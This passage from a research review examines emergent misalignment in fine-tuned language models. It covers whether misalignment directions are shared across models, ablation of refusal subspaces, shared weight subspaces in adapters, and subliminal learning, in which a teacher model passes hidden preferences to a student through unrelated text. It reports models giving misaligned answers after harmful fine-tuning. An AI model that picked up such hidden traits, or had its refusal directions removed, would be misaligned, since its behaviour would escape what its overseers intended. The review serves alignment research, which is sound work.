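Evidence from another model suggests that the relevant directions exist before fine-tuning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a copy of Llama-3.3-70B that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial data. Adding an honesty vector from the original model lowered this rate to 21–24%.

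### When misalignment directions don't match

Other studies have found several misalignment directions instead of one. Hunter compared six vectors from fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The average direction for two models trained on bad medical advice was at 100° to the average for two trained on profanity and malicious content, and the two groups shared only 5.6% of their variance. Vectors from the profanity and malicious-content models were still 57–64% effective at steering the bad-advice models, while vectors from the bad-advice models were only 12–15% effective at steering the others. Nearly perpendicular vectors can still produce the same behaviour, as the b and v example shows.

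This evidence is weak because each type of misalignment is represented by only one or two trained models. Hunter trained the profanity and malicious models, while other groups trained the medical ones, so the angle could also reflect a difference in training method. The draft's introduction describes a dominant shared component, but its conclusions reject one.

Li, Dai and colleagues provide stronger evidence by varying the format of the training data.

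| Original model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

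Training on conversations about odd but harmless tastes in music gave nearly the same direction as training on dangerous medical advice. Rewriting the medical advice as code changed the direction much more than switching the topic to music did. The high cosine similarities may therefore reflect the conversational format more than a general representation of harm.

Removing a direction taken from a different model can also increase misalignment. In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised them to 15.3%. Removing a random direction would show whether this increase is specific to the insecure-code direction.

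Two further studies are consistent with a model having several misalignment directions. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports nearly orthogonal misalignment directions for different subjects in a related setting. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found several "misaligned persona" features, and a toxic persona feature controlled the behaviour most strongly. A model could have one dominant direction for conversational data and others that matter more for other kinds of data.

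### Whether overlap predicts side effects

The amount of overlap between two behaviours' directions might predict how much an intervention on one will affect the other. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, tested this with five kinds of request that models should refuse, such as requests for pirated material or help with scams. They estimated a two-dimensional subspace for each kind, removed it from the activations, and measured the change in the model's preference for refusing over complying.

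| Model | Average overlap | Change for the same kind of request | Average change for other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.67 | 4.06 | 3.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.27 | 5.03 | 4.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.33 | 3.11 | 2.99 |

Removing the subspace for one kind of request affected the other kinds almost as much. The overlap between two subspaces only weakly predicted the size of this effect, with a correlation across pairs of 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B. Mistral-Small-24B showed a different pattern. The largest effects occurred mainly when two subspaces overlapped and the removed one also lay close to the directions that carried the decision to refuse.

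The method probably weakened the correlation, because Sharma and colleagues removed the decision directions before measuring overlap but restored them for the intervention. Removing any of the subspaces could then damage the same decision, even if the subspaces otherwise had little in common.

Overlap also can't explain why side effects are often one-sided, because A overlaps with B exactly as much as B overlaps with A. Suppose behaviour A lies along (1, 0), behaviour B lies along (1, 1)/√2, and the decision depends only on the second coordinate. Removing A's direction never changes the decision because it leaves the second coordinate alone, but removing B's direction turns A's activation from (1, 0) into (½, −½), which changes the decision.

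A better test for fine-tuning is to measure the geometry before training. Li, Dai and colleagues took 822 prompts that a model could answer harmfully and measured how far each was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to closer prompts. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Averaging the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts probably strengthened the correlation. Closer prompts were also more open-ended for three of the four datasets, but not for insecure code.

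Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in activations. At layer 32 of two 32-billion-parameter models, a prompt's overlap with the training prompts explained 84% of the variation in how closely its activation shift matched theirs, compared with 3% for random directions. Much of this follows from the model applying the same weights to every prompt. If training changes a layer's weights by ΔW, an activation x shifts by ΔWx, so a prompt whose activation is a mixture of training activations shifts by the same mixture of their shifts. This explains how training can affect new prompts, but not why it makes the answers harmful.

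### Shared directions in weights

A shared weight subspace describes how weights vary across models, not how one model's activations vary across inputs. Either kind of sharing can exist without the other. For example, suppose two adapters add (a₁·x)b and (a₂·x)b to a layer's output, where a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular. Both shift activations along b, but their weight changes, flattened into vectors, are perpendicular because their inner product is (b·b)(a₁·a₂) = 0.

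In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) propose that networks with the same architecture converge on a common low-dimensional subspace of weights, whatever their task. They studied over 1,200 models, including 500 adapters for Mistral-7B, about 500 vision transformers and 50 versions of LLaMA-3-8B. For each layer, they pooled the models' matrices, subtracted the average and applied principal component analysis to the columns or rows. In the Mistral adapters, 16 or fewer directions held most of the information at every layer.

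These directions preserved much of what the models had learned. When the researchers used only 16 directions per layer to rebuild five vision transformers that had not been used to find the subspace, average accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.8%. They also trained new image classifiers by adjusting only the coefficients along existing directions, so they trained 10,000 numbers instead of 86 million. Accuracy was 90.1% on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images, compared with 92.8% for full training. On flower images, it was 90.1% compared with 98.8%.

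One objection is that neurons in models fine-tuned from the same base perform similar functions in the same positions, so even unrelated tasks may produce similar changes. Ban and Ji (2025) confirmed part of this objection in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*. They trained adapters for LLaMA2-7B on classification and summarisation. The adapters' A matrices were highly similar when trained from the same random seed, but had little in common when the seeds differed, even for the same task.

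The reason lies in the training equations. B starts at zero, and the gradient for A is a multiple of B, so A barely changes at first. In Ban and Ji's experiments, A stayed close to its random starting values throughout training. If 500 rank-16 adapters began with the same A, their A matrices would all span nearly the same 16 directions, even if their tasks had nothing in common.

This doesn't explain all of the sharing, because the B matrices remained more similar than the A matrices across both seeds and tasks. B has to learn its directions from the gradients at the layer's output, which depend on both the task and the later layers of the base model. Those layers are identical for every adapter, so the similarity of the B matrices could still come from the common base.

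Networks trained from scratch avoid this problem, because their hidden neurons have no common order. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt nine such image networks from a shared subspace and kept 77.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for the originals. How surprising this is depends on how many directions they kept and how well random subspaces of that size would do. Their mathematical link between tasks and weights assumes common pretrained weights, and they don't present it as a proof of universality. The common-base objection still applies to their language model examples, most of which are fine-tuned versions of a few base models.

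### A shared cause or a shared starting point

The same question applies to emergent misalignment. Fine-tuned models could share a direction because their training data taught them the same thing, or because most training changes their common base model in similar ways.

Comparing harmful and harmless training from the same base model can help separate these explanations. Nadaf found that three harmful fine-tunes shifted activations in very similar directions, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Random adapters are untrained, so models trained on harmless advice would be a fairer comparison. The first training step on ordinary chat raised the preference for misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code, so some of the early change is common to training on almost any text. But the final behaviour depended on the content. After training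 on four subjects, 26.9% of answers were misaligned when the training data was harmful, and 1.0% when it was harmless.

Fine-tunes of the same base model don't necessarily share a direction, since Li, Dai and colleagues found cosines near zero between their directions. Something in the training data must also matter, but it could be the format as easily as the harmful content.

In subliminal learning, a "student" model acquires a preference from text that a "teacher" model generates, although the text never mentions the preference. For instance, a teacher with a preference for bears can pass it on through lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a single direction largely controls this transfer. Removing that direction from the teacher's activations eliminated nearly all the transfer.

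*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that subliminal learning requires teacher and student to start from the same weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it can occur without shared starting weights, but that sharing them can make a large difference. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student, and the median increase in those cases.

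| Teacher and student (Pythia) | Share of runs | Median increase in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some preferences even passed between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. Part of the signal seems to be in the text. Tang, Anand and Paulo generated new lists that matched only how often the teacher used each number, and these kept 40–92% of the transfer between identical Pythia models. Separately trained models may therefore respond alike because they learned similar associations from text, although a common starting point adds much more transfer in Pythia. Among the OLMo models, sharing initial weights but not training text gave no clear advantage.

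A similar design could settle the question for emergent misalignment. Researchers could take two separately pretrained models and fine-tune separate copies of each on harmful advice, harmless advice in the same format, and harmful code. If harm is the shared cause, the two copies of each model trained on harmful data should share a direction that the harmless copy lacks. The researchers could then learn a mapping between the two models' activations from ordinary text, and use it to remove one model's misalignment direction from the other. If this reduced misaligned answers more than removing a mapped direction from harmless training did, a common starting point couldn't explain the difference.
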